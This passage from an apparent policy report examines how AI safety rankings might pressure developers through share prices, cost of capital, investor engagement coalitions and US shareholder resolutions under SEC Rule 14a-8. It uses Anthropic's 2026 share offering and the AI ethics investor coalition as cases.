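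Some investors did miss it. Rzeźnik and colleagues found that a fall of one standard deviation in a company's score (a fairly typical amount) was associated with abnormal returns about 1% lower per month. This held even for companies whose score had dropped while their rank among all companies stayed the same or improved, so the investors were reacting to the number and not to news. Data from the trading app Robinhood suggested that these were small investors. Professional funds did not sell, and many had already had access to the new scores for a year. Prices recovered within five months. Before then, some of the companies whose scores had fallen bought back their own shares cheaply, so the mistake may have benefited those companies.

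This is good evidence that a published score can move a share price by itself, and that the movement fades when it is based on a misunderstanding. The investors who reacted were small ones, which rankers who focus on big institutions might not expect.

*Does a Change in the ESG Ratings Influence Firms' Market Value?* (2024), from the Politecnico di Milano, examined more than 840 rating updates by MSCI and Refinitiv at 75 large companies around the world between 2016 and 2021. It found no significant abnormal returns for upgrades, downgrades or confirmations in the 12 trading days starting two days before each update. A window that short could not have picked up an effect that takes 19 months to peak, so the result doesn't contradict the one from Berg and colleagues. It suggests that a ranker who checks the share price in the week after publication will usually see no effect, even if the ranking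 affects the price later.

### Whether a lower price makes capital more expensive

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that selling shares barely changes what a company pays for capital, because other investors are happy to buy them. Their formula gives the extra yearly return that shunned companies must offer compared with other companies:

**extra return ≈ M × D × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)**

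M is the additional return investors demand for owning shares instead of safe assets, which Berk and van Binsbergen put at 6%. D is the shunned companies' share of the market's value (27%), g is the fraction of invested money that shuns them (2%), and r is the correlation between shunned shares and the rest (0.93, where 1 would mean that they move exactly in step). With these figures, the extra return is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, so a company that paid 8% for capital would now pay 8.0044%.

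The effect is small largely because of the high correlation. If shunned shares behave almost exactly like other shares, an ordinary investor can hold more shunned shares and fewer others at almost no extra risk, and needs only a tiny discount to do so. Even using the highest estimate of responsible investors' share of the market, about 33%, Berk and van Binsbergen get an effect of only 10.6 basis points. They think responsible investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

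They also checked the prediction against the FTSE4Good US index, a list of companies that meet certain ESG standards. Vanguard's social index fund, the largest of its kind, tracks a version of it. Joining the index between 2002 and 2021 raised a company's share price by 0.24% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A single AI developer's shares are a less close substitute for the rest of the market than the shares of a quarter of all US companies, so this case needs the full formula, which also multiplies the result by the square of the ratio of the shares' volatility to the market's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes up 2% of the market, its shares have a correlation of 0.6 with other shares, and they are two and a half times as volatile as the market. If investors with 2% of the money in the market avoided its shares, its cost of capital would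 rise by about 1 basis point. On $100 billion of capital, that is $10 million a year, which is enough to justify a whistleblowing policy but not a long delay to a new model.

Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025) reply most directly to Berk and van Binsbergen in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, by considering who is available to buy the shares that green funds sell. Index funds hold every company in proportion to its size and don't buy more of one because a green fund has sold it. Only active investors can take the unwanted shares, and they demand a bigger discount when there are few of them. In a model of 500 companies in which green funds drop the five worst polluters every year for ten years, the cost of capital of the worst polluters rises by up to 24 basis points and their share prices fall by up to 6.3%. About 70% of the eventual price fall comes as soon as investors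 learn of the plan. A fund that announces which grades it will exclude, and when, could therefore have most of its effect on share prices before it sells anything.

Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2024), in *Climate Capitalists*, studied what companies believe their cost of capital to be. Before 2016, polluting and green companies perceived similar costs. Since then, polluting companies have perceived a cost roughly 1 percentage point higher than green companies have, a gap over 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate. Some of the largest energy companies and utilities now assume a lower cost of capital for their greener divisions. Because companies act on these beliefs, a threat that economists consider negligible could still change an investment plan. But the beliefs changed after a surge of money into climate-conscious funds, and AI safety has had no comparable surge.

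| Source | Assumption | Extra cost of capital for shunned companies |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen | 2% of money shuns them | 0.44 basis points |
| Berk and van Binsbergen | 33% of money shuns them | 10.6 basis points |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5% of investors are green, half the rest trade actively | 1 to 2 basis points |
| Cheng and colleagues | 15% are green, a tenth of the rest trade actively | 18 to 24 basis points |
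| Gormsen and colleagues | Companies' own perceptions after 2016 | About 100 basis points |

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known historical test, and its results support the sceptics. Universities, pension funds and legislators pressed companies to leave South Africa, and many did. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), found that announcements of this pressure had little discernible effect on the value of companies and banks with South African operations, or on South Africa's own markets. They attribute this to how little business the companies did there.

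That result concerns share prices and does not show that the campaign failed politically. Lenders had a more visible effect. In 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, other banks followed, and within weeks the government suspended repayment of much of the country's foreign debt. The banks worried about repayment as well as their reputations. Unlike a fund that sells shares, they withheld money that the borrowers needed.

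### What downgraded companies changed

Berg and colleagues found no significant change in companies' capital spending in the two years after a downgrade or an upgrade, as one would expect if the cost of capital had hardly moved.

They found that firms made some reforms, but only in corporate governance, which covers matters such as running the board and preventing corruption. Governance scores rose after downgrades and slipped after upgrades, while environmental and social practices did not improve after downgrades. The researchers suggest that governance changes are cheaper and less controversial. That fits the leverage condition, since a small loss can justify only a cheap change.

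Even the governance result could partly reflect mean reversion. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when measured again, so scores would tend to rise after downgrades and fall after upgrades even if the ratings had no effect. Mean reversion is probably not the whole explanation, because environmental scores did not bounce back in the same way. But MSCI's governance scores also feed into the ratings whose effect the study was measuring, and the researchers warn against a firm causal reading of the governance result.

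### What a bad rating could have cost Anthropic

A fall in the share price hurts a company most when it is selling new shares. In November 2026, Anthropic itself sold 956,351,354 shares in the main offering at $83 each, for $79.4 billion. At a price 2.37% lower, or $81.03, the same shares would have raised about $1.9 billion less. The loss would have been about $2.2 billion including the additional shares that the banks bought under their option, which Anthropic reported two days later.

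The smaller figure is still more than six times the $300 million that a three-month delay cost the imaginary developer in the earlier example. But Anthropic is much bigger than that developer, and a delay that cost it a ninth of its third-quarter revenue would cancel the benefit of avoiding the lower price.

The 2.37% fall may not apply to a share offering. It is an average for companies whose shares were already trading, and it built up over a year as funds adjusted their holdings. Banks set the price of a new share within days, based on the orders they have collected, and the company keeps the money if the price falls later. The planned range was $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so even the lower price in the example would have been above the range.

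The estimate is also based on MSCI downgrades, not on low grades in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic has the highest grade of the nine companies in the index, so a fund that used it to pick the best company in each industry would buy Anthropic, while a fund that refused to own anything graded below a B would have to avoid all nine. Because these uses lead to opposite decisions about Anthropic, a ranker needs to decide which one it wants before approaching a fund.

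### The statement of 18 November 2026

Anthropic's critics tried to reach investors before the sale. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of using a reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the organisers' newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

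The statement came out before the price did. *Prominente Koalition* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German news article about the statement, is time-stamped nearly six hours before Inquisitr's report of the price.

The statement did not stop the sale or push the price below the range. It is impossible to say whether it had a smaller effect, because without it the price might have been $84, or still $83. Investors had been placing orders for days, so most had probably made up their minds before it appeared. The usual way of estimating an abnormal return can't be used here, because it compares a share with its own earlier behaviour and Anthropic's shares had never traded. The Milan researchers used 30 trading days of earlier prices for each company. If the statement works as slowly as an MSCI downgrade, its largest effect would not appear until mid-2028, by which time many other things will have affected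 Anthropic's share price.

The statement was also a poor test of a ranking, since it did not compare Anthropic with other companies and contained no specific request to investors. Its main accusation may even have appealed to some of them. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to shareholders as a core advantage. An investor who cares only about returns and believes Anthropic will build such AI first has a reason to buy.

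Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, although the institute's AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first. These positions are consistent, since the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. But a fund manager could reasonably be unsure whether Anthropic's C+ is a recommendation or a warning, and Anthropic could point to the signatures if a future edition gives it a lower grade.

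Hart, one of the signatories, wrote *Exit vs. Voice* (2020) with Eleonora Broccardo and Luigi Zingales. The paper found that selling shares is a less effective way to make companies behave responsibly than keeping them and using one's influence. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise advise responsible investors to buy shares and use their votes, or to pay for worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money. Investors' votes count for little at Anthropic, however, because the founders hold a majority.

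A ranker who wants to affect a share offering should publish before the banks start collecting orders, and should tell funds what to ask. OpenAI's planned listing is the next obvious chance. By the time its banks announce a price range, it will probably be too late to influence many buyers.

### Whether raters, indices or lenders use AI safety grades

No ESG rater, index provider or large bond buyer is publicly known to use the AI Safety Index or SaferAI's scores. MSCI scores companies on 37 issues, such as carbon emissions and corruption. Sustainalytics gives the most weight to data privacy and security, staff management, and corporate governance when rating business software companies, according to a Morningstar article quoted by Rzeźnik and colleagues. These topics overlap with parts of the AI Safety Index, but not with its questions about controlling AI that exceeds human abilities.

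A ranking could still influence MSCI indirectly. MSCI's analysts use company disclosures and news reports, so a scorecard that prompts a developer to publish a whistleblowing policy, or leads newspapers to report a safety failure, might eventually change the developer's rating. This effect is limited because MSCI rates each company relative to others in its industry. If it compared AI developers only with one another, the best of a poor group would still get a good rating.

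Even if MSCI fully adopted an AI safety score, it would not reach the three private developers, because they have no listed shares for an ESG fund to sell. At Alphabet or Meta, the score would be one of dozens of items in the rating of a huge advertising business, and might not change the company's grade.

Bond buyers have more direct influence on a company because they lend it money. If the buyers of Meta's $30 billion bond sale in October 2025 had demanded an extra tenth of a percentage point in interest, Meta would have paid another $30 million a year. A company that borrows regularly also has to go back to lenders for more. But lenders care mainly about repayment, so a safety grade would interest them only if it helped to predict large fines, lawsuits or a ban on a product. Nobody has yet shown that any AI safety ranking does this. A ranker could start by comparing past grades with companies'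 later losses, but with about a dozen companies and only a few years of grades, the result will be uncertain for some time.

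## Getting shareholders to question a company

In investor engagement, investors keep their shares and write to the company or meet its managers in private to ask for a change in some practice. Engagement suits rankers because shareholders rarely have time to work out what to ask and can take their questions from a benchmark.

### How a benchmark turns into a letter

The group behind the index of drug companies mentioned earlier has worked with investors for longer than any rater of AI developers has existed. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Access to Medicine Collective Investor Engagement Signatory Handbook 2026* (2026) describes the procedure:

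1. The foundation scores 20 drug companies and identifies specific improvements that each could make.
2. Investors sign a public statement supporting the index.
3. The foundation assigns one to four lead investors to each company. It considers how much of the company they own, whether they have staff for the work, how close they are to its headquarters and how well they followed through in earlier rounds.
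4. The lead investors write to the company and meet its managers at least once a year. Support investors help with the research and repeat the message in their own dealings with the company.
5. If the company does too little, investors consider escalation, such as a letter to the board, public criticism, a vote against a director or a shareholder resolution.

Each investor decides alone whether to escalate, partly because of the law. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026) explain in *Coordinated Engagements* that investors who agree to act together to influence a US company may count as a group that must publicly disclose its coordination. British rules are looser. Anyone organising a joint letter to an American AI developer would benefit from legal advice before drafting it.

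The Access to Medicine Foundation's *100+ investors endorse the Access to Medicine Index* (2020) counted 103 signatories to the investor statement, with more than $14 trillion under management. By July 2026 the signatories' combined assets exceeded $22 trillion, according to the foundation. But signatories promise only to review the index's analysis and take it into account "as appropriate". This light commitment probably explains why so many signed, but it also means that a ranker with a hundred signatures still has to find the few investors who will question companies.

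Investor support has also not produced much on the requests that would cost companies the most. The 2024 index had 147 investor signatories, but ESG Investor reports that companies agreed only two new non-exclusive voluntary licences in the period the index covered. These licences let other manufacturers make a patented drug.

### The coalition on ethical AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their contribution to the United Nations' development goals, has applied the same procedure to AI. For its Digital Inclusion Benchmark, it checks, among other things, whether technology companies publish principles for developing and using AI. In 2020, 14 of the 100 companies in the benchmark did. A year later, Adobe became the fifteenth.

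The Alliance responded by recruiting investors. These investors published a joint statement in April 2022 and began contacting companies that September, according to the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI, 2025), a large investor network. The group, which started with 32 members managing $6.9 trillion, asked 44 companies that had no AI principles to publish some. Between 2022 and 2024, 19 of the 44 did.

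In February 2024 the investors asked companies for more through the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), which calls on them to show who oversees AI, how they apply their principles to particular products, and how they assess the effects on human rights. The number of target companies rose to 81. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). Fidelity International, Boston Common, Candriam and Amundi led the coalition, and 14 civil society groups advised it.

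The $11.3 trillion is everything these firms manage, including bonds and shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI, so it is a poor guide to how much of any one target they own. In the joint engagements that Dimson and colleagues studied, which also involved trillions of dollars, the investors together owned an average of 1.4% of the company they were writing to.

### Which AI developers answered

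Of the 76 companies that investors had tried to reach since 2022, 52 replied and 31 agreed to a meeting. The World Benchmarking Alliance lists the companies by name, which engagement groups rarely do. It counts a bare acknowledgement as a reply, so the table below separates acknowledgements from dialogue where the report gives enough detail. The last column covers feedback on any part of the benchmark, not only AI.

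| Company | Reply to investors | Feedback to the benchmark's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Full dialogue, with access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes, more responsive than most US platforms | Yes |
| Tencent | Yes, more responsive than most US platforms | Yes |
| Baidu | Yes, extent unclear | Yes |
| Alphabet | Acknowledgement at most | Yes |
| Amazon | Acknowledgement at most | Yes |
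| Meta | None | Yes |
| Apple | None | Yes |
| Nvidia | None | Yes |
| Oracle | None | Yes |

Only three of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index appear on the list, through Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. The other six were private in November 2025, so these funds had no listed shares that would give them standing to question those companies. Anthropic, Z.ai and xAI's owner SpaceX have since gone public, and the coalition could add all three to its list.

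Microsoft was the only one of the five largest technology companies to engage actively. The others more likely stayed silent because they faced no consequences than because their founders controlled them. Their shares were in heavy demand, and no coalition member had said it would take any specific action if a letter went unanswered. Founder control might explain the silence of Meta and Alphabet, but Amazon, Apple and Nvidia also avoided dialogue without that protection.

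All ten companies did give feedback to the benchmark's researchers, perhaps because a correction can raise a public score, while a private meeting brings no public credit. Meta ignored the investors but answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and Alibaba did the opposite. A ranker should therefore approach each company both directly and through investors before concluding that it won't talk.

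A letter's effect also depends on who receives it. Investors usually reach a company through its investor relations staff, who can involve the people responsible for AI or keep them out of the discussion.

### Whether the coalition caused the change

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* makes the case for the coalition with the original 100 companies. The number with AI principles rose by one before the coalition existed and by 14 between its formation in early 2022 and the 2023 benchmark. (The 2025 progress report makes it 15.)

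The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors began their outreach in September 2022 and the Alliance published the new count in March 2023, so the investors had about six months to persuade companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of that period. By early 2023 customers, journalists and regulators were asking technology companies about AI, and a company might have published principles in response to any of them.

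Some more direct evidence comes from the World Benchmarking Alliance, which reports that several companies said privately that pressure from the coalition had started or sped up their work on principles. These accounts are useful evidence, although the companies are unnamed and a company has good reason to tell its shareholders that it listened to them.

From 2023 to 2024, the number of companies with AI principles, now out of 200, rose from 52 to 71, while the share of those principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%. The number mentioning human rights still rose, from about 31 to about 38, so the share fell mainly because most of the newcomers left the subject out, not because companies were deleting it. These newcomers did the minimum needed to meet the original request, which was to publish principles.

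Progress has since slowed. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) counted 77 companies with principles in July 2026, only six more than in September 2024, although the coalition had by then doubled its membership and contacted many more companies. The slowdown may partly reflect new scoring criteria, and the companies still without principles are presumably the hardest to persuade. But if investors' letters had been the main cause of the earlier rise, more letters would probably have sustained it for longer.

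A fair test would compare the companies that investors approached with similar companies that they didn't, and the coalition's records allow a rough version of this. Investment International reports that in August 2022 the Alliance wrote to 130 companies in the benchmark without AI principles, and seven replied straight away. Investors then approached 44 companies, which leaves roughly 86 that had received the Alliance's letter but no approach from the coalition's investors. The investors probably added nothing if 43% of the 86 also published principles by 2024, as 19 of the 44 did, but probably helped if only 15% did.

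Even this comparison could mislead, because investors would have chosen companies they owned or that seemed likely to agree. The 86 would have to match the 44 in size, country, industry and how much AI they sell. Choosing at random would be better. A coalition cannot write to every company at once, so it could draw lots to decide which ones to contact in the first year and use the rest as the comparison group.

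### A letter tested by experiment

For *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) worked with an index provider that runs stock market indices for climate-conscious investors. Its published rules already said that it would gradually drop companies without a science-based climate target, which is a target that the independent Science Based Targets initiative has checked against the Paris Agreement. The index provider could write to 300 of the 1,227 eligible companies, and the researchers chose those 300 by random selection within each country.

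The index company's chief executive wrote to the chair of each company's board in February 2022 to explain the rule and the timetable for exclusion, and to ask the company to commit to a target by the end of the year. The chief executive also mentioned that large investors backed the index. The researchers then checked the initiative's public register, which neither the index company nor the recipients could edit.

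| After one year | Received the letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 300 | 927 |
| Committed to a target or had one verified | 63 (21.0%) | 146 (15.7%) |
| Had a verified target | 12 (4.0%) | 42 (4.5%) |

The letter raised the share of companies committing by 5.3 percentage points, or about 16 extra companies. If the letter had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than 4% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 90% confidence interval running from a 6% to a 64% increase in the likelihood of a commitment.

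The 146 companies in the right-hand column committed without any letter. They matter just as much, because a coalition that had written to them would have claimed every one as a success. Without a comparison group, the index company could have announced that 63 of its 300 targets had agreed, when about 47 of those 63 would have done so anyway.

At first the letter produced only promises, since its recipients were no more likely than other companies to have verified targets. The later results are more encouraging. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024), a working paper that has since been updated, estimates that the letter raised the share of companies with commitments or targets by 6.4 percentage points within two years, and that reported emissions were about 18% lower after four. The emissions figure is surprisingly large, because if the extra 6.4% of companies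 had cut their emissions to zero and no others had changed, the average cut would have been only about 6%. Either the letter also influenced companies that would have committed anyway, or the estimate is too high.

The threat behind the letter was small. Exchange-traded funds tracking these indices held a little over $100 million, or about $50,000 for each of the 1,964 companies in them. But similar indices from other providers had about €62 billion behind them, and the recipients couldn't know how much money would follow the rule. In terms of the leverage condition, the letter raised p by making the chair of the board aware of a loss the company had overlooked, without increasing what the company stood to lose. Funds that already exclude companies with poor ratings could do the same at little cost.

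Every company in the experiment faced the same exclusion rule, so it doesn't show what a letter achieves without a threat. Heeb and Kölbel also left out 63 companies that a much larger investor campaign, Climate Action 100+, was already pressing, so the result doesn't cover the very biggest emitters. They warn against applying the result to expensive reforms or vague threats.

### How often requests succeed

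Records of ordinary engagement are less reliable than an experiment, but they cover many more kinds of request. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş 2015) summarises a study of 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to change practices at 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. The manager succeeded in 18% of all attempts, 24% of those about corporate governance and 13% of those about environmental and social issues. Successful attempts took a year and a half on average. Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and could afford the change.

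Making requests jointly matters a great deal. In the same study, environmental and social requests that the manager made with others succeeded 45.2% of the time, against 2.8% for those it made alone. Some of this gap may arise because the manager joined with others on easier requests, but it is still large enough to take seriously.

Dimson and colleagues later studied joint engagements that PRI's staff coordinated. Of the 1,077 with known results, 52.7% succeeded. The success rate was 72.6% for engagements with a designated lead investor and 32.8% for those without one. When the researchers allowed for differences among companies and among investor groups, a lead investor still added 23 to 31 percentage points to the success rate.

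PRI's staff decided which projects would have leaders, so the difference doesn't simply come from keen investors volunteering for promising cases. But nearly all the early projects had no leaders and nearly all the later ones did. Companies may have become more willing to agree over those years, and the data can't fully separate that change from the effect of having a leader. The groups without leaders were larger and managed more money, which is another reason for a ranker to spend less time collecting signatures and more on finding one investor who will run the campaign.

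A good lead investor usually has a large stake in the company and comes from the same country. Leading takes time, but it may help a fund attract clients' money. Investment managers attracted more of it after successful engagements, and those who had led attracted still more. A ranker can mention this when asking a busy fund to lead.

These success rates probably overstate the effect of engagement. Many PRI projects counted any rise in a company's score, however small, as a success, so some successes could be mean reversion. Heeb and Kölbel point out that investors may also ask for things they know a company is already planning. One project about climate lobbying succeeded with every company, but support for a limit on warming was growing worldwide at the time.

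### Asking a frontier developer to accept an outside audit

A ranker might want investors to ask a developer to let an outside organisation audit its safety work and publish the findings. This is harder than asking for AI principles, mainly because of the cost. The auditor's fee is trivial for these companies, but delaying a model could be expensive. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in its third quarter, so a two-week delay that reduced sales by a tenth during that time would cost it about $260 million. Developers will also worry about leaks.

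Investors could start by asking for an audit of whether, over the past year, the developer did what its own safety framework promised. This audit would cause no delays. It would reveal less about the next model than testing before release, but the company would find it much easier to accept. It would also show whether the company's practice matches its written policy, which SaferAI's scores do not.

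The request must also be specific enough that a company can't satisfy it with little effort. Labs already buy private tests from firms such as Gray Swan, and a developer asked to "accept independent scrutiny" could point to one of those. The letter should specify who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor may see, and the deadline, and it should state that the auditor may publish without the company's approval. In its current criteria, the ethical AI coalition asks only that companies use external consultants for adversarial testing "if possible".

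The climate initiative's register lets companies take on the burden in stages. A company first commits publicly, which takes little effort, and then has 24 months to submit a target. If it misses the deadline, the initiative marks it as "removed" in the register. A ranker could keep a similar register of audit commitments and give the same embarrassing label to developers that let theirs lapse.

The consequence is the weakest part. No fund has publicly said that it will exclude a developer that refuses an audit, and a letter with no such rule behind it may get the same reply that the coalition got from Meta. The ranker would first need to persuade a few funds to write the rule into their policies, with a date. The funds needn't be large, judging by the $100 million behind the climate indices. But company chairs could not easily tell how much more money was behind those indices, whereas the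 board of a developer worth a trillion dollars might quickly find out that three small funds were bluffing.

The evidence favours having a large American shareholder write to the chair of the board. Boston Common, the only American firm among the coalition's four leaders, is small compared with the companies it would be writing to. At Anthropic, the letter should also go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

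Microsoft is probably the best company to start with, although it isn't graded in the AI Safety Index. It responds to investors and has agreed to a similar review before. After shareholders objected to its work for government agencies, it hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess the effects on human rights and published the findings. That review fell short of the audit described here because Microsoft chose and paid the reviewer, and because the subject was government contracts rather than dangerous capabilities. If Microsoft agreed to a fuller audit, investors could cite it in every later letter.

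OpenAI's planned listing gives fund managers another chance to ask for an audit.

Letters to Alphabet have achieved little, and shareholders have moved on to proposals at the annual meeting. SHARE (2026), a member of the ethical AI coalition, publicised one asking for formal board oversight of AI. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 40 investors and Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed another proposal, about the risks of governments using Google's technology.

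## Filing a shareholder resolution that rests on a ranking

A fund whose letters go unanswered can put its request to all the other shareholders. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, a company must print a qualifying shareholder resolution in its proxy statement and list it on the voting card, so the filer reaches every voter without paying for the mailing. Boards nearly always print a reply, so a company that ignored investors' letters, as Meta did, usually answers in public.

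Most resolutions are advisory, which means that the board may refuse even a request that wins a majority.

### Who may file

The text of the rule, the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, requires a filer to have held voting shares continuously for one of three periods:

| Value of shares | Minimum time held |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | Three years |
| $15,000 | Two years |
| $25,000 | One year |

Shareholders cannot pool small holdings to reach a threshold, though several who each qualify may file together. Each shareholder may file one resolution per meeting, and it may be at most 500 words long, including the supporting argument. The filer must offer to meet the company 10 to 30 days after filing, keep the shares until the annual meeting, and present the resolution there or send someone who can. The company must normally receive the resolution at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous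 year's proxy statement.

A ranker could buy $25,000 of shares and file a resolution a year later, but finding a fund that already qualifies is quicker. According to the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020), foreign private issuers are exempt, so the rule doesn't cover Alibaba. Z.ai is listed only in Hong Kong, so it is outside the American system.

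### What a company may leave out

The rule gives companies 13 grounds for excluding a resolution that meets the filing requirements. One covers resolutions that would bind the board on matters state law leaves to the board, so filers write "shareholders request" instead. Another covers resolutions about ordinary business operations. The SEC's staff traditionally made an exception for major policy questions, but in February 2025 they began to consider whether the question was significant for the particular company, which made exclusion easier. A company may also leave out a request it has already largely met.

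A company may exclude materially misleading statements from a shareholder resolution. "Google DeepMind scored 20% for safety" would be one, because SaferAI scored only the wording of DeepMind's safety framework. The filer should say what the score measures and when the rater gave it. Alphabet could also exclude a resolution asking it to obtain a B in the AI Safety Index, because a company may exclude a request it has no power to carry out, and Alphabet doesn't award the grades. It is safer to ask for the specific change that would improve the score.

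A company may also exclude a resolution if shareholders have voted on substantially the same subject in the past five years, most recently within the past three, and the latest vote won too little support. The minimum is 5% if shareholders voted on the subject once in those five years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times.

Many filers win concessions without a vote. In August 2022 the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace filed a resolution asking Microsoft's board to report on how the company's lobbying aligned with its principles. By mid-November Microsoft had promised to disclose more and the investors had withdrawn the resolution, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). Filers should decide in advance which promise would be enough for them to withdraw, and by what date the company must keep it.

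### The rule in December 2026

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a resolution first asked the SEC's staff whether they would object. Microsoft broke with this custom in October 2025 when it excluded a resolution calling for an independent chairman without waiting for the staff's answer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025). It had asked in August, but the federal government shut down before the staff replied.

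The staff stopped assessing almost all such requests the following month. In August 2026 they stopped replying to any, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). A company that excludes a resolution must still send its reasons to the SEC and the filer, but a filer who disagrees must now negotiate or sue.

Companies haven't used this freedom much so far. *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals* (Hunter, 2026) cites a law firm's count that 66% of known resolutions had reached the ballot by mid-June 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. Filers brought six federal lawsuits and five ended in their favour, though they presumably sued only over their strongest cases. In a July speech quoted in *SEC Fully Withdraws from Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* (Gunderson Dettmer, 2026), the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins,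 concluded that staff involvement was "unnecessary". He also urged companies to exclude more resolutions.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether shareholders can put a resolution on the company's ballot. The proposal would also let managers vote on resolutions that the company's proxy card doesn't list, on behalf of any shareholder who returns the card without ticking a box to refuse.

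Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, expects states that compete for companies to devise sensible rules. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report that market participants instead fear a race to the bottom. The fear is reasonable, because boards usually take the lead in choosing where to incorporate and few want more resolutions. Webb and Gambetta also report that a lawsuit could pause the change.

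Rule 14a-8 is still in force. Comments closed on 20 November, and a final vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points against the repeal. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' filing rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*), which is another reason for a ranker to start there.

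### The first possible filings at Anthropic and SpaceX

Investors in Anthropic's offering received their shares around 20 November 2026. If the rule survives and the shares stay at or above the $83 offering price, they can first file on these dates:

| Shares bought at $83 | Cost | Earliest filing |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | $25,066 | November 2027 |
| 181 | $15,023 | November 2028 |
| 25 | $2,075 | November 2029 |

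These buyers will therefore miss the 2027 annual meeting. Whether the largest of them can file for 2028 depends on when Anthropic sends out its 2027 proxy statement. If it sends the statement on 24 April, the date Alphabet filed its own in 2026, the deadline for 2028 will be 26 December 2027, about five weeks after the first buyers have held their shares for a year. If it sends the statement before about 19 March, the deadline will pass before anyone who bought in the offering has held shares for a year, and they will have to wait for the 2029 meeting.

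Someone who owned voting shares before the listing could argue that they can file earlier, since the rule doesn't say the shares must have been listed throughout. Amazon and Google cannot file using their Class N stock, because only shares that carry a vote on the resolution count. The founders can defeat any resolution at Anthropic, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust would see a large vote from outside shareholders.

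SpaceX listed in June 2026, so under the SEC's Rule 14a-8 a buyer with $25,000 of shares could file from June 2027. But SpaceX is a Texas company, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies require filers to hold $1 million of shares, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. These conditions apply only if a company adopts them in its governing documents, so a fund that wants to file should read SpaceX's charter and bylaws before buying shares. If the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, the Texas conditions could determine whether anyone but a large institution can file a resolution about xAI.

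### What filers have asked about AI

The table lists the main AI resolutions at four large companies. Vote figures from 2023 and 2024 are rounded. Later figures come from Microsoft's official results (2025) and from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of Alphabet's filings.

| Meeting | Request | Votes for | Related action by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | About 21% | First yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, promised before the vote |
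| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 17% | None known |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | About 10% | None known |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 18% | None known |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on sources of AI training data | About 36% | None known |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.31% | None known |
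| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on checks against human rights abuses by customers | 26.34% | Summary of a review in June 2026 |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 13.36% | None known |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.75% | None known |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship by generative AI | 0.69% | None known |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.21% | None known |
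| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9.26% | None known |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | New risk committee in October 2025 |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | 1.50% | None known |

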